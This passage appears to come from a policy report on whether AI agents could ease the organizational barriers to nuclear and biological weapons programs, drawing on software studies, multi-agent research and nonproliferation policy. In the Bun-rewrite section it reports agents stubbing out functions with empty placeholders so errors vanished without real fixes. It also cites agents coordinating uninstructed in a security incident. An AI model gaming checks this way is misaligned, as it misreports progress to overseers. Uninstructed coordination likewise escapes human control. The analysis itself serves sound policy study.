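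Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that builds on Kremer's. At each stage, output depends on what the previous stage delivered and on human effort, and the important quantity is how easily one can replace the other. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is close to that extreme. If the two inputs matter equally, a single stage then follows the formula

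Y = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

where A is the work arriving from the previous stage, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying A by ten raises it by 26 percent, and no increase in A, however large, can raise it further. Only more human effort, or a tool that does some of the human part, gets output past that limit. The equal weights are an assumption made for this example, and real tools also help at later stages, but the calculation shows how a huge gain in writing code can add so little to the finished product.

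This result is harsher than the earlier ten-stage example suggested, where a perfect specialist at one stage doubled the odds that the whole project would work. But that example dealt with the chance of success, while Demirer and colleagues measured the quantity of output, and more code isn't necessarily more reliable code. A tool that reduced mistakes at every stage could help a project more than one that produced more work for somebody to check.

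Counting releases is also an imperfect measure, because a team that publishes a new version every month may put more into each one without changing the count. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four marketplaces for applications. The number of new applications rose in most of them, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any. The data do not show whether many of the extra applications were poor or people had trouble finding the good ones, and they leave out software that companies build for their own use.

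### One engineer and 64 agents

In both studies, the gain shrank where people still did the reading and deciding themselves. AI could remove that limit only by doing this work too, and in one recent project agents did much of it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using agents to translate the 535,496 lines of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, into another programming language. He supervised about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once, and finished in 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

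He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and had it write the results into a guide for all the agents. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the translator's reasoning, so they had less reason to accept its assumptions.

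The process went wrong several times. Within about two minutes of the full start, agents were running commands that disrupted one another's unfinished work. Sumner had Claude forbid those commands, and then split the agents among four separate copies of the code. Later, when he told the agents to get the program to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders, which removed the error messages without solving the problems. The agents had no superior to fear, but their behavior resembled that of staff in weapons programs who reported progress they had not made. Sumner changed the instructions, and a few hours later the behavior had stopped.

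Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks, all passed before Sumner merged the new version into the main program. He and his colleagues later found and fixed 19 new faults. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of its Fable 5 model, so he had an interest in a good result. But other people can inspect the product. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, examined the copy of Anthropic's coding tool on his computer and found that it contained the new version of Bun.

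This is the best evidence so far that agents can carry out a large task divided among them, but Sumner did most of the managing. He chose the method, set up the roles, noticed when the agents were interfering with one another and decided when the work was finished. Claude wrote and edited the workflows at his request, which is also part of a manager's job, though a smaller one. The project therefore shows that one person can direct a much larger effort than before, but not that the agents could have done the work without him.

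The agents also had little need to coordinate. A group of 64 has 2,016 possible pairs, but almost none of the agents had to talk to one another, because each worked on its own files and followed the same guide. The original programmers had already settled how the parts of Bun fit together, the kind of knowledge Henderson and Clark say firms find hardest to keep up to date. Sumner asked for a translation that kept this design. His main change was to divide the program into about 100 separate units, which caused some of the hardest problems. He had not prepared for this adequately, so the agents had to work out where code belonged when units depended on one another in a circle.

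Other researchers have also given agents management roles. In the Virtual Lab, which Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, one AI agent headed a research group and led meetings with agents in specialist roles. A human researcher set the goal and gave general guidance. The agents designed candidate proteins for use against COVID-19, and people then made and tested them in a real laboratory. Agents can also organize themselves when nobody wants them to. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had coordinated without instruction in a security incident that July.

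### Why groups of agents fail

Teamwork may contribute nothing to an AI team's success. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found that a single agent with the same tools and information often matched or outperformed a group, at much lower cost.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025), the best-known study of how teams of AI agents fail, examined more than 1,600 records of agents working together in seven popular systems. It found 14 kinds of failure, in three groups: designers left the task or the roles unclear, agents misunderstood one another or worked from different information, and nobody checked the result properly. A historian of the American biological program would recognize all of these. Cemri and colleagues also draw a comparison with human organizations, in a passage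 quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026): "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed".

Cemri and colleagues also predicted that better models alone would not fix these failures. In an early version of their study, they tried clearer roles and better handoffs between agents, but *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that these changes alone did not solve the problem either. The agents they studied used models much weaker than those of 2026. Sumner had both a stronger model and a careful organization, so his success doesn't show which mattered more. His account does support Cemri and colleagues in one respect, since he fixed most of his problems by changing the rules and the division of labor while keeping the same model.

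*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) agrees that groups of agents often fail in the same ways as human teams, and says some of these failures can be more common among agents. It is often hard to name a single cause of a failure because several can act together, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows each failure to have several labels. Single causes are also hard to identify in the weapons histories, which offer far fewer cases.

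Whether more agents help depends on how their work is combined. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) notes that extra agents reliably improve results when they attempt the same problem and vote on the answer, because the majority can outvote a mistake. Suppose five agents are each right 70 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 84 percent of the time. If they instead work in sequence, each depending on the one before, all five steps succeed only about 17 percent of the time. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of voting. Debate among agents can even do harm. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes research in which pressure to agree made agents abandon correct minority views.

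*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested the effect of group size. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The researchers gave eight web programming tasks to groups of one to 32 agents and measured how much text the models processed, which determines the cost. The amount per agent fell until the group had about eight members, then rose.

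Wu and colleagues call this an optimum, but total cost rose with every agent added, so a single agent was the cheapest way to do any of the tasks. Cost per agent may have fallen only because each agent had less to do. This part of the study didn't measure whether larger groups built better software or finished sooner. Sumner used eight times as many agents as the supposed optimum, probably because his task was so easy to divide.

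In a separate test, Wu and colleagues had one agent coordinate specialists and limited how much the specialists could talk to one another. This arrangement matched other systems in quality and cost but took longer. Human organizations also slow down when every decision has to pass through one person.

### Can agents lead research?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. The rise is so large that some of it is probably real, but an outsider would want to know which decisions Claude made, how often a supervisor overruled it, and whether people outside the company would have given the same ratings.

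OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. Each intervention may take only a few minutes, in which case one researcher could supervise many agents. But the agents still need a supervisor who can tell when the work has gone wrong.

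There is less outside evidence, but it points to the same weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the scientists who wrote the papers rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with another company's model, had much the same result. Two papers is a very small sample, and scientists may judge an unfamiliar approach to their own question too harshly, though they also know best what would count as an answer.

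These reports are consistent with each other if agents have improved faster at carrying out research plans than at judging the value of the results. The Procter & Gamble experiment found a milder form of the same problem, since AI gave people better ideas but did not help them pick the best ones.

### What makes these tasks easier to coordinate

Agents did best where a machine could check their work. Sumner's agents had a compiler, which rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and a large set of tests. In the studies by He, Demirer, Kirgis and their colleagues, work slowed or failed where a person had to decide instead whether the code was sound, the product ready or the finding correct. Physical projects have fewer automatic checks, and those checks usually take longer.

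Software also gives feedback quickly. In the last week of Sumner's project, his team's servers ran 135 builds that tested all or part of the program. If each trial of a physical process took a week, running 135 of them one after another would take more than two and a half years. A project can run several physical trials at once, but each then needs its own equipment and operators, while another copy of an agent needs only more computing power.

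Failed attempts cost little in software. Sumner's project cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, including the false starts. When agents disrupted one another's work, he stopped them, changed the instructions and started again, losing only time. In a factory or a laboratory, a failed attempt can use up scarce material or damage a machine, and the next attempt may not begin from the same conditions. The earlier calculation assumed that a project could make three tries at each stage, which is nearly always possible in software but may not be in physical work.

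Programmers also keep unusually complete records. Every change that Sumner's agents made is in the project's history, and the code contains everything a computer needs to run the program, so an agent that joins late can read what the others have done. People who work with materials and machines leave much of what they do out of their notes. Sometimes they do not know which part of the work mattered, as happened at the plant that made Fogbank.

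Even for a program, someone had to decide what counted as working. Sumner could leave so much to his agents because Bun already had tests, and they did not depend on the language he was translating from. He had started writing Bun in 2021, and the tests recorded five years of experience with what could go wrong. People building something new have to learn most of that as they go.

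## Which organizational barriers to weapons could AI lower, and which would remain?

Weapons programs lack most of the advantages that software projects offer AI agents, but AI could still help with some organizational functions. The table lists the functions on which past programs failed and rates the evidence that AI can perform them. "Shown" means AI has performed the function in a real project, "plausible" means simulations or small experiments suggest it could, and "absent" means the only support is opinion or argument. All the evidence comes from ordinary work, not from weapons programs.

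| Function | How a past program failed on it | What AI has done | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing who knows what | Soviet scientists could not find out who had already solved their problem | found the right employees in Zuin and colleagues' simulations | plausible |
| Joining stages | Soviet work ran into trouble between laboratory and factory | kept Bun's parts working together during its translation | shown for software, absent for physical work |
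| Dividing and scheduling work | American officials kept reorganizing their biological program | ran workflows that Sumner had planned | shown for software under supervision, plausible elsewhere |
| Learning from failed trials | Soviet staff felt pressure to falsify results | corrected code that had failed automatic tests | shown for software, plausible for laboratory work |
| Institutional memory | American staff no longer knew how to make Fogbank | worked out tutors' unstated methods from records | plausible |
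| Keeping people loyal and quiet | Iraq replaced good scientists with party loyalists | nothing that anyone has measured | absent |
| Obtaining money, sites and materials | American biological projects stopped and started with their funding | nothing that anyone has measured | absent |

The evidence that AI could lower organizational barriers is strongest for work done mainly by reading and writing, but many of the failures in the histories had other causes. With an AI system that could search every Soviet institute's reports, a scientist could probably have learned that colleagues elsewhere had solved his problem. But Soviet leaders deliberately kept the institutes apart. Because anyone able to query the system could have learned about the whole program, the leaders who most needed it would also have had the most reason to restrict it.

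AI also can't learn from failures that people hide. Mahdi Obeidi was too afraid to give Hussein Kamel a realistic date for Iraq's first centrifuge, and he would have had the same reason to mislead a computer system that Kamel could read. New instructions were enough to stop Sumner's agents from reporting false progress, but frightened staff will remain afraid until their superiors behave differently.

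The lack of evidence on materials matters most for nuclear weapons. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, an expert study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Bajema and Zarka (2025) conclude that AI does not greatly reduce the cost or risk of a nuclear program, because it cannot produce fissile material. Some of their experts expected AI to help programs find suppliers, but nobody in the study tested this.

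### If a program needs fewer people

The best argument that AI lowers the organizational barrier is that a program needs fewer people if AI does part of the specialists' work, even if AI manages nobody. Most of the difficulties in the histories grow with the number of people. By the earlier arithmetic, shrinking a group from fifty members to ten reduces the possible links between members from 1,225 to 45, and the chance of exposure from about 64 percent to 18 percent.

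Leaders might also no longer have to trade competence for loyalty. In the earlier example, one candidate in fifty had the right skills and one in fifty was trustworthy, so a leader would need a pool of about 25,000 people to find ten who were skilled and trustworthy. If AI supplied the skills, ten trustworthy people would be enough, and the leader could find them in a pool of 500.

Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that AI may soon replace some of the skilled people a state needs to design a bomb and conceal the work. In the worst case, they think, it could rival whole design teams within a few years. Bajema and Zarka list smaller teams among the economic forces that could change biological and chemical weapons work. It is an inference that these smaller teams would also be more competent. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden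 and Rose Hadshar made a similar argument about seizures of power: a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with AI no longer needs their cooperation.

The argument works only to the extent that AI replaces people completely. At the software company He and colleagues studied, AI increased developers' output, but people still had to review much of it. A weapons program might likewise get more work out of the same number of people. If its members still need expertise to judge what AI tells them, the leader has to look for competence as well as loyalty, which raises the necessary pool back to 25,000. A smaller team also has fewer people to notice mistakes and loses more of its knowledge when someone leaves.

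AI is also more likely to replace designers than the people who build and run plants. Allison and Herzog themselves say that AI can add only so much, because even a perfect design does not supply material or speed up its production. A nuclear program would still have to coordinate the people at its large industrial sites. The argument that AI lets a program use fewer people is stronger for biological programs, because they can be smaller.

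### Would a smaller program be easier to hide?

Allison and Herzog built a model of the contest between states that hide nuclear work and the inspectors and intelligence agencies that look for it. They define

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

where P is a state's ability to avoid detection in year t, D is the world's ability to detect it, and RAI stands for "relative advantage index". P starts at 20 and D at 50, so detection begins well ahead. When AI progress levels off, they calculate a 16 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt to build a weapon within ten years. When P at first doubles about every seven months and detection improves only at its recent pace, the chance is 33 percent. It rises to 76 percent if more states make the attempt as detection falls behind.

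The model is meant to structure the problem rather than to forecast, and that is the right way to read it. Its seven-month figure comes from the general pace of AI progress, and no measurement shows that concealment improves at the same speed. The model also leaves out organization. Better AI raises P directly, as if every state could use it equally well, so we cannot use the results to judge whether bad management would slow a program.

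AI may also make weapons programs easier to detect. INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, expects AI to help both reveal and conceal violations of the Biological Weapons Convention. A program that replaces people with a company's AI system has fewer potential human witnesses, but the company becomes a potential witness if it can monitor how people use the system.

### What no model was trained on

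The best argument on the other side is that some knowledge does not exist until somebody does the work. No model can have learned in training how a process will behave at a particular site, because people find that out only by running trials there. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that even the Soviet and American programs, with all their specialists, sometimes had contamination problems they could not solve and agents that failed partway through the process.

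Bajema and Zarka reach a similar conclusion by considering the data available to AI models, which limits what the models can do. Little public data exists on the stages that turn an agent or a material into a weapon, because those stages have few civilian uses. Governments also classify much of what they know about nuclear designs. AI should therefore help most at the early stages, where weapons work resembles ordinary science, and least at the later ones, where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the main difficulty lies.

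She also wants analysts to ask whether a new technology needs special expertise of its own, and what might make that expertise hard to acquire. Bajema and Zarka find that AI often does need it. People who can build advanced AI systems rarely work in the same institutions as chemists, biologists or nuclear engineers, and automating a laboratory creates new tacit knowledge instead of simply removing the need for the old kind. A program that adopts AI this way has one more specialty to coordinate. This applies mainly to custom systems, since almost anyone can use a chatbot.

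However, a gap in a model's training doesn't prevent it from helping people interpret new results. Sumner's agents couldn't have seen the new version of Bun, which did not exist yet, but they learned from each error message. A fault that appears at only one site is also new to the human experts who have to explain it. Still, people would have to run the trial, wait for the outcome and record it honestly. So the argument gives good reason to expect physical testing to stay slow, but less reason to expect AI to be useless to the people doing it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's other main point, that users without expertise cannot judge the advice, will matter less if the advice becomes reliable.

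The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that AI can substitute for tacit knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire, and that physical barriers still matter but are weakening. Its reasons for the second claim mostly concern access, such as insiders and suppliers that do not screen their customers. Even if the report is right about access, a group that obtained everything it needed would still have to make the stages fit together, which can be the harder task, as Libya's unopened crates show.

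Scholars of nuclear weapons disagree in much the same way. According to Allison and Herzog, Montgomery expects states to have trouble adopting new technologies and integrating them into their nuclear programs, as they did in the past. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is a general-purpose commercial product, so most states will already have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the army's drone operations. The amateur radio enthusiasts at Los Alamos are a similar case. Both examples show that a country can draw on skills its people learned for other reasons, but Ukraine's army could recruit openly. A secret program may be unable to hire capable AI users even if the country has many of them.

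### Expert opinion before and after AI agents

In a year-long study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka collected expert opinion on how AI could affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. They reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, sent out a survey of about 150 questions and held a workshop where experts from government, universities and industry discussed the results and imagined near-term scenarios. Between 20 and 42 people answered each core question on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons.

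The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". For nuclear weapons, they expected it to make design and manufacturing more efficient without making the weapons accessible to many more states. For biological weapons, they expected AI to help most in early research and, for well-resourced programs, in production as well. But they thought living organisms would remain unpredictable and hands-on skill essential. For chemical weapons, they expected useful but limited gains, because large-scale production and safe handling still require experienced people and suitable facilities. Across all three, they considered disinformation and operational planning the most immediate risks.

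The study also lists organizational capacity as a core barrier that remains even with advanced AI, alongside tacit knowledge and hands-on skill. This finding bears most directly on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, but it is hard to know how much weight it deserves. The survey asked about stages of weapons development, operational planning and disinformation, but not about organization as a separate topic. The published results use phrases such as "most respondents" without percentages, so readers cannot tell how many disagreed. Bajema and Zarka also deliberately favored experts who advise governments, and most respondents came from the United States and its allies. People with such similar careers may share assumptions, including that organization matters.

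Another limitation is that the study came out in September 2025 and describes AI agents mainly as something developers were working toward. The experts gave their opinions before Sumner's agents rewrote Bun and before hundreds of agents coordinated an attack without instruction in July 2026. Their doubts about false answers may already be partly out of date, but their doubts about fissile material and their remarks about bureaucratic inertia and departments that do not cooperate still apply. Bajema and Zarka warned that rapid progress could quickly change their assessment.

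AI agents were already in wide use when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* on July 31, 2026. The brief draws on experts from member firms and from the wider AI safety and biosecurity fields, and it covers agents that operate specialized biological software. Using several such programs together normally takes someone who knows which one suits a task, how to prepare the data and how to pass one program's results to the next. The Forum expects that agents may soon do this across much longer sequences of work. It cites a June 2026 RAND assessment in which agents could already choose and operate some of these tools.

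This is systems integration of a kind, and it goes beyond what Bajema and Zarka's experts were asked to consider. The Forum argues that the risk comes from how the components work together, so nobody can judge it by testing each component alone. Henderson and Clark made much the same point about the parts of a product. But the agents in the brief mostly connect pieces of software. They do not link a laboratory to a factory or persuade rival institutes to share results.

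The Forum also suggests that agents could ease practical difficulties by coordinating tasks and changing plans when conditions change, even if the science stays as hard as before. That would be full organizational help. The only source it cites for this is RAND's 2024 exercise, in which chatbots made no significant difference to the teams' plans. The suggestion may well be right, since today's agents can do far more than those chatbots, but the Forum calls its findings preliminary and ran no tests of its own.

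### States with a base, or small groups?

Expert views on who would gain most from AI can seem inconsistent. The Forum is concerned about both beginners and experts. Bajema and Zarka report that states with strong expertise and resources stand to gain the most, but in the same study they say that AI gives mid-level actors the greatest advantage in biological and chemical weapons and may affect new nuclear programs more than established ones.

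These statements are compatible if a program's gain from AI depends on both what it lacks and how much help it can use. An advanced state can use almost any help but has already solved most of its problems. A small group lacks nearly everything, including the skill to act on good advice. Someone in between, such as a trained scientist with no weapons experience, may lack a lot and still be able to use the help.

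Hymans argues that the states that most needed foreign help with their nuclear programs had the least capacity to absorb it. Users can ask AI to explain its instructions as often as necessary, which they can't do with a smuggler's blueprint. AI may therefore raise absorptive capacity as well as depend on it, although it can't repair an unreliable electricity supply like Libya's.

The answer also depends on how one measures the gain. Suppose a project has ten stages, all of which must succeed, and AI halves the chance of failure at five of them but doesn't help with the other five, which are physical. Without AI, a capable state has an 80 percent chance of passing each stage, and a small group has a 30 percent chance.

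| | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Times as likely | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable state, ten stages | 10.7% | 19.3% | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| Small group, ten stages | 0.0006% | 0.03% | 48 | 0.03 |
| Small group, two stages | 9% | 19.5% | 2.2 | 10.5 |

In the ten-stage project, AI makes the small group 48 times as likely to succeed, but the group's chance is still only about 1 in 3,500. More than 300 such groups would have to try for AI to add as many expected successes among them as it adds for the one state. The last row shows a less ambitious project with two stages, one of which AI improves. There the small group gains more than the state did, by either measure.

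The numbers are invented, and real stages do not fail independently, but the comparison helps explain why experts disagree. Someone thinking of a weapon that takes many stages will worry mainly about states, while someone thinking of a simpler kind of harm will worry about small groups, and may be right to. For weapons that take many stages, the evidence so far favors the view that established programs would gain most, because they have the people to test AI's advice and the sites and materials that AI can't supply.

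Technologically advanced countries may be the most likely to try to build a bomb. Allison and Herzog base their estimate of how often states attempt it partly on about ten such countries that know how to produce fissile material but have chosen not to build weapons. Organization is probably not what stops these countries, so AI could matter to them more by making the work quicker or easier to hide than by making it possible. In a paper on AI and international stability, OpenAI counts planning and coordination among the AI capabilities that matter most to governments, though this is a developer's expectation and not a test result.

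### What would decide it

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes that the US National Academies of Sciences or the National Institutes of Health observe scientists who already use AI and record what it helps them do, where they get stuck and how they solve the problem. This would produce better evidence than more expert opinion, especially if the observers followed whole teams over months.

Civilian manufacturers regularly move processes for making harmless products from one site to another, and these transfers might be the most useful evidence to watch. If companies with good AI systems could do this without sending anyone from the original site, the Soviet experience at Stepnogorsk would be a much weaker guide to future programs. If they still had to send people and the work took about as long as before, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case would be stronger.

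Staff numbers in laboratories and factories would test the argument that AI could let fewer people build a weapon. If these workplaces began to deliver the same results with a third of the staff, it would be reasonable to expect smaller weapons programs too. If they kept the same staff and produced more, there would be little reason to expect weapons programs to become easier to coordinate or conceal. The figures would have to come from physical work, because savings in software may not carry over.

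Researchers could test who gains most from AI by giving the same harmless project to teams of specialists and teams of beginners, half of each with AI and half without. If AI helped the specialists more, states with existing expertise would have the advantage. If it closed most of the gap between beginners and specialists, small groups would benefit more. Anthropic's crop exercise did not allow this comparison because every team used AI.

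Researchers would also have to work faster than they usually do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes a June 2025 roundtable of more than fifty experts. One participant pointed out that the research influencing policy that year dated from 2024 and had tested models from 2022. The participants warned against assuming either that impressive answers amount to real capability or that current obstacles will last. A three-year study of teams would also produce results about outdated models, unless the researchers repeated it with new models as they came out.

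Evidence from weapons programs themselves will probably come too late to help. If a government is using AI to manage a secret program today, outsiders may not learn for decades how well it worked.

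## What does the organizational barrier imply for model release and export controls?

If organization is the main barrier to biological weapons, governments have more reason to disrupt secret programs than to restrict information, because few groups could use the information well. This argument would weaken if AI could coordinate a program's work, because the same information would become more useful to people who now fail to use it well.

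Ben Ouagrham-Gormley favors disruption. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she asks governments not to make regulation their first response to a new technology. She accepts that AI is not benign, but she proposes observational studies of scientists and wants any rules to be based on them. She argues that rules based on exaggerated threats may limit useful medical and industrial work and waste money.

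Brent and McKelvey draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They call for broader benchmarks and suggest that developers use them to retrain a model before release, but add that even these may not be enough. The Federation of American Scientists lists broader measures for discussion, without claiming that its roundtable endorsed them. Developers could grade access to biological AI capabilities by risk, and companies that make DNA to order could check customers and orders more carefully. Checking orders makes sense on either view of organization, because it applies when a design has to be turned into physical DNA.

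### How disruption is supposed to work

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks export controls are useful even when they fail to keep equipment from a weapons program, because they cause integration problems. Solving these problems takes extra research, which exposes what the program's staff do not know. She therefore wants more money for the US State Department's EXBS program and for projects under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, both of which help countries with weak export controls improve them.

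The mechanism is plausible, but she gives no estimate of the delay it causes. AI might shorten that delay, though probably by less where the research requires physical testing.

Inspections, or the fear of them, interrupt a program's work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the program may then be unable to resume where it left off, in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues), an essay collection commissioned by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The damage depends heavily on how much knowledge the program loses. Suppose each month of work carries a 10 percent chance of an interruption.

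| Work a stage needs | Average time if an interruption costs one month | Average time if an interruption wipes out all progress |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.7 months | 8.8 months |
| 24 months | 26.7 months | 115 months |

Real interruptions fall between the two columns. The threat of inspection should therefore most disrupt programs whose work takes a long time and whose know-how is mostly in people's heads. A program that kept thorough records, perhaps with an AI system to search them, would lose less. But the records would also be evidence, so a program that expects inspectors has a reason to destroy them.

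The Biological Weapons Convention still doesn't provide for routine inspections. The United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001, partly because it thought nobody could verify a ban on work with so many civilian uses. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the United States overlooked the value of disruption. In Eden and colleagues, she suggests the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a model, since its inspectors make regular site visits even though chemicals also have many civilian uses.

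Tristan Volpe, a political scientist who also wrote for the collection, places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for verifiable agreements, because civilian and military work are closely connected and hard to tell apart. His claim is compatible with hers, since his concerns whether inspectors could establish that a state has complied, and hers whether they would disrupt the work of a state that hasn't. A laboratory that complies has no reason to pack up before a visit, so most of the disruption should fall on violators. But governments may still refuse to open their companies to inspectors who can't settle whether anyone has cheated.

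Spelling thought her proposals would be hard to carry out and their effects hard to measure. She answered that this is true of all nonproliferation policies. It seems especially true of hers, because they succeed by delaying programs that outsiders may never learn about.

In another of the essays, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane doubt that governments can do much to limit what states can build. They would deny materials and expertise to terrorist groups, but they think states have too much money and too many trained people for this to work. They would instead make a weapons program riskier for states through greater transparency, better methods of tracing attacks and firmer penalties. Iraq had money and trained people and still struggled, which counts against their pessimism about limiting capability. But a government could try both to limit capability and to deter, because delaying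 a program also leaves more time for the threat of penalties to change a leader's mind.

### What governments have done with the idea

Treaty diplomats have known about tacit knowledge since at least August 2015, when the United States submitted a paper titled "Tacit Knowledge: The concept and its implications for biological weapons proliferation". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it among the documents of a meeting of experts in Geneva. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that the paper cites her work and Vogel's and urges the convention's members to develop a common understanding of tacit knowledge for judging future threats. She thinks this would work better than the usual lists of worrying technologies.

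The paper was not binding. According to UN Geneva's *Biological Weapons Convention Expert Meeting Concludes* (2015), the meeting was part of a program to discuss issues and promote common understanding and effective action. In the same forum, Switzerland proposed a committee to review new technology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley liked the idea but wanted the committee to include people who use the technology and social scientists who study research, because technical experts alone might not ask what skills the technology requires.

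After the Soviet collapse, Western governments paid former weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in her book that most American-funded projects preserved communal knowledge that would otherwise have faded, because they kept these scientists at their old institutes, with their old colleagues, on research related to their former work. She would have preferred to pay them to leave the field. Spelling agrees that employing groups of researchers together requires close oversight.

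Her theory supports her, since a specialist who leaves takes only a personal share of what the team knew. But scattered specialists are harder to track, and part of the purpose was to know where they were. Whether dispersal was safer depends on how much one emigrant could do for a new employer. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states rarely relied on foreigners for major parts of their programs, which suggests that one emigrant could usually do little.

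### The dispute over H5N1

Restricting publication is the most direct way to control information. The US government considered it in 2011 and 2012 for two papers on the H5N1 influenza virus, one for *Nature* and the other the eight-page *Science* article that followed fourteen years of preparation and research. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, first opposed publishing the papers as written and then reversed its position.

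According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the board changed its mind because a World Health Organization meeting of scientists who worked with influenza viruses brought out details that the board's first review had missed. She takes this as a reason for officials to include practitioners when they assess a technology. In her book, she also opposes publication limits in general. She argues that few readers could repeat such work from a paper, and that secrecy can slow preparation for a natural outbreak and make other countries suspect a military purpose.

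The reversal supports her point about who should take part in these decisions. It is weaker evidence that publication is safe, because it concerned two papers, and scientists in a field have an interest in publishing. Her argument about replication is also much stronger for untrained readers than for a state laboratory that already employs specialists. Egert, who attended a later meeting of the board, thought the board was still relying on flawed assumptions. He noted that it had admitted in its own working paper that it is difficult to estimate risk from possible consequences without knowing how likely they are.

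In late 2014, the government paused some research that could make certain viruses more dangerous while it worked out a new policy. This moved the decision to a stage before publication. Information can't be withdrawn once a journal publishes it, so wrongly withholding a paper is easier to correct than wrongly publishing one. AI makes this difference more important, because a paper that few people can use today may become usable by more people once a later system can explain what it leaves out.

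### Releases that nobody can take back

Developers face a similar decision about whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company that keeps the weights and sells access can watch for misuse, add safeguards or withdraw the model. If it publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy privately, and the company can't recall the copies.

How well a model can help with organization depends partly on the software around it. Sumner, for example, improved his agents' work several times by changing their rules rather than the model. A model might therefore coordinate badly when tested at release, but coordinate well later if somebody builds better agent software for the same weights. Developers' current thresholds would not necessarily catch this, since Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons concerns scarce expertise.

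Keeping the best models closed also delays the spread of their capabilities for only a limited time. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's index of general capability, the gap was about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Another Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. None of these figures measures how well models coordinate people or one another, so the lag in coordination could be shorter or longer.

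Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's advice to observe users before regulating works well for a model that a company can withdraw, but badly for published weights, because the observations would come after the decision to publish. A developer could follow her advice by selling access first, watching how research teams use the model, and publishing the weights later if it found nothing alarming. Waiting would delay the benefits of open models, which let outsiders study AI directly and let laboratories keep their data private. It would also do little good if a competitor published a similar model a few months later.

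Being unable to recall a released model matters less once better ones exist. If open models keep improving, a weapons program would have little use for a two-year-old copy, and the latest release decision would always matter most. But people have had the least time to study the latest model.

### Who hears that the weapons are easy?

Public warnings can also affect who tries to build a weapon. In a 1999 memo, al-Zawahiri wrote that such warnings had drawn al-Qaeda to biological weapons, and he also mentioned how hard it was to defend against these weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley quotes the memo in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* to argue that officials promote bioweapons when they exaggerate how easy they are to build. She wants governments to stress instead that building them is slow, expensive and usually unsuccessful.

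She calls this policy dissuasion and prefers it to persuading enemies that an attack would fail against good defenses. The COVID-19 pandemic showed the world how poor American defenses were, she says, so boasting about them would convince nobody. She also worries that visible military preparations could look like a weapons program.

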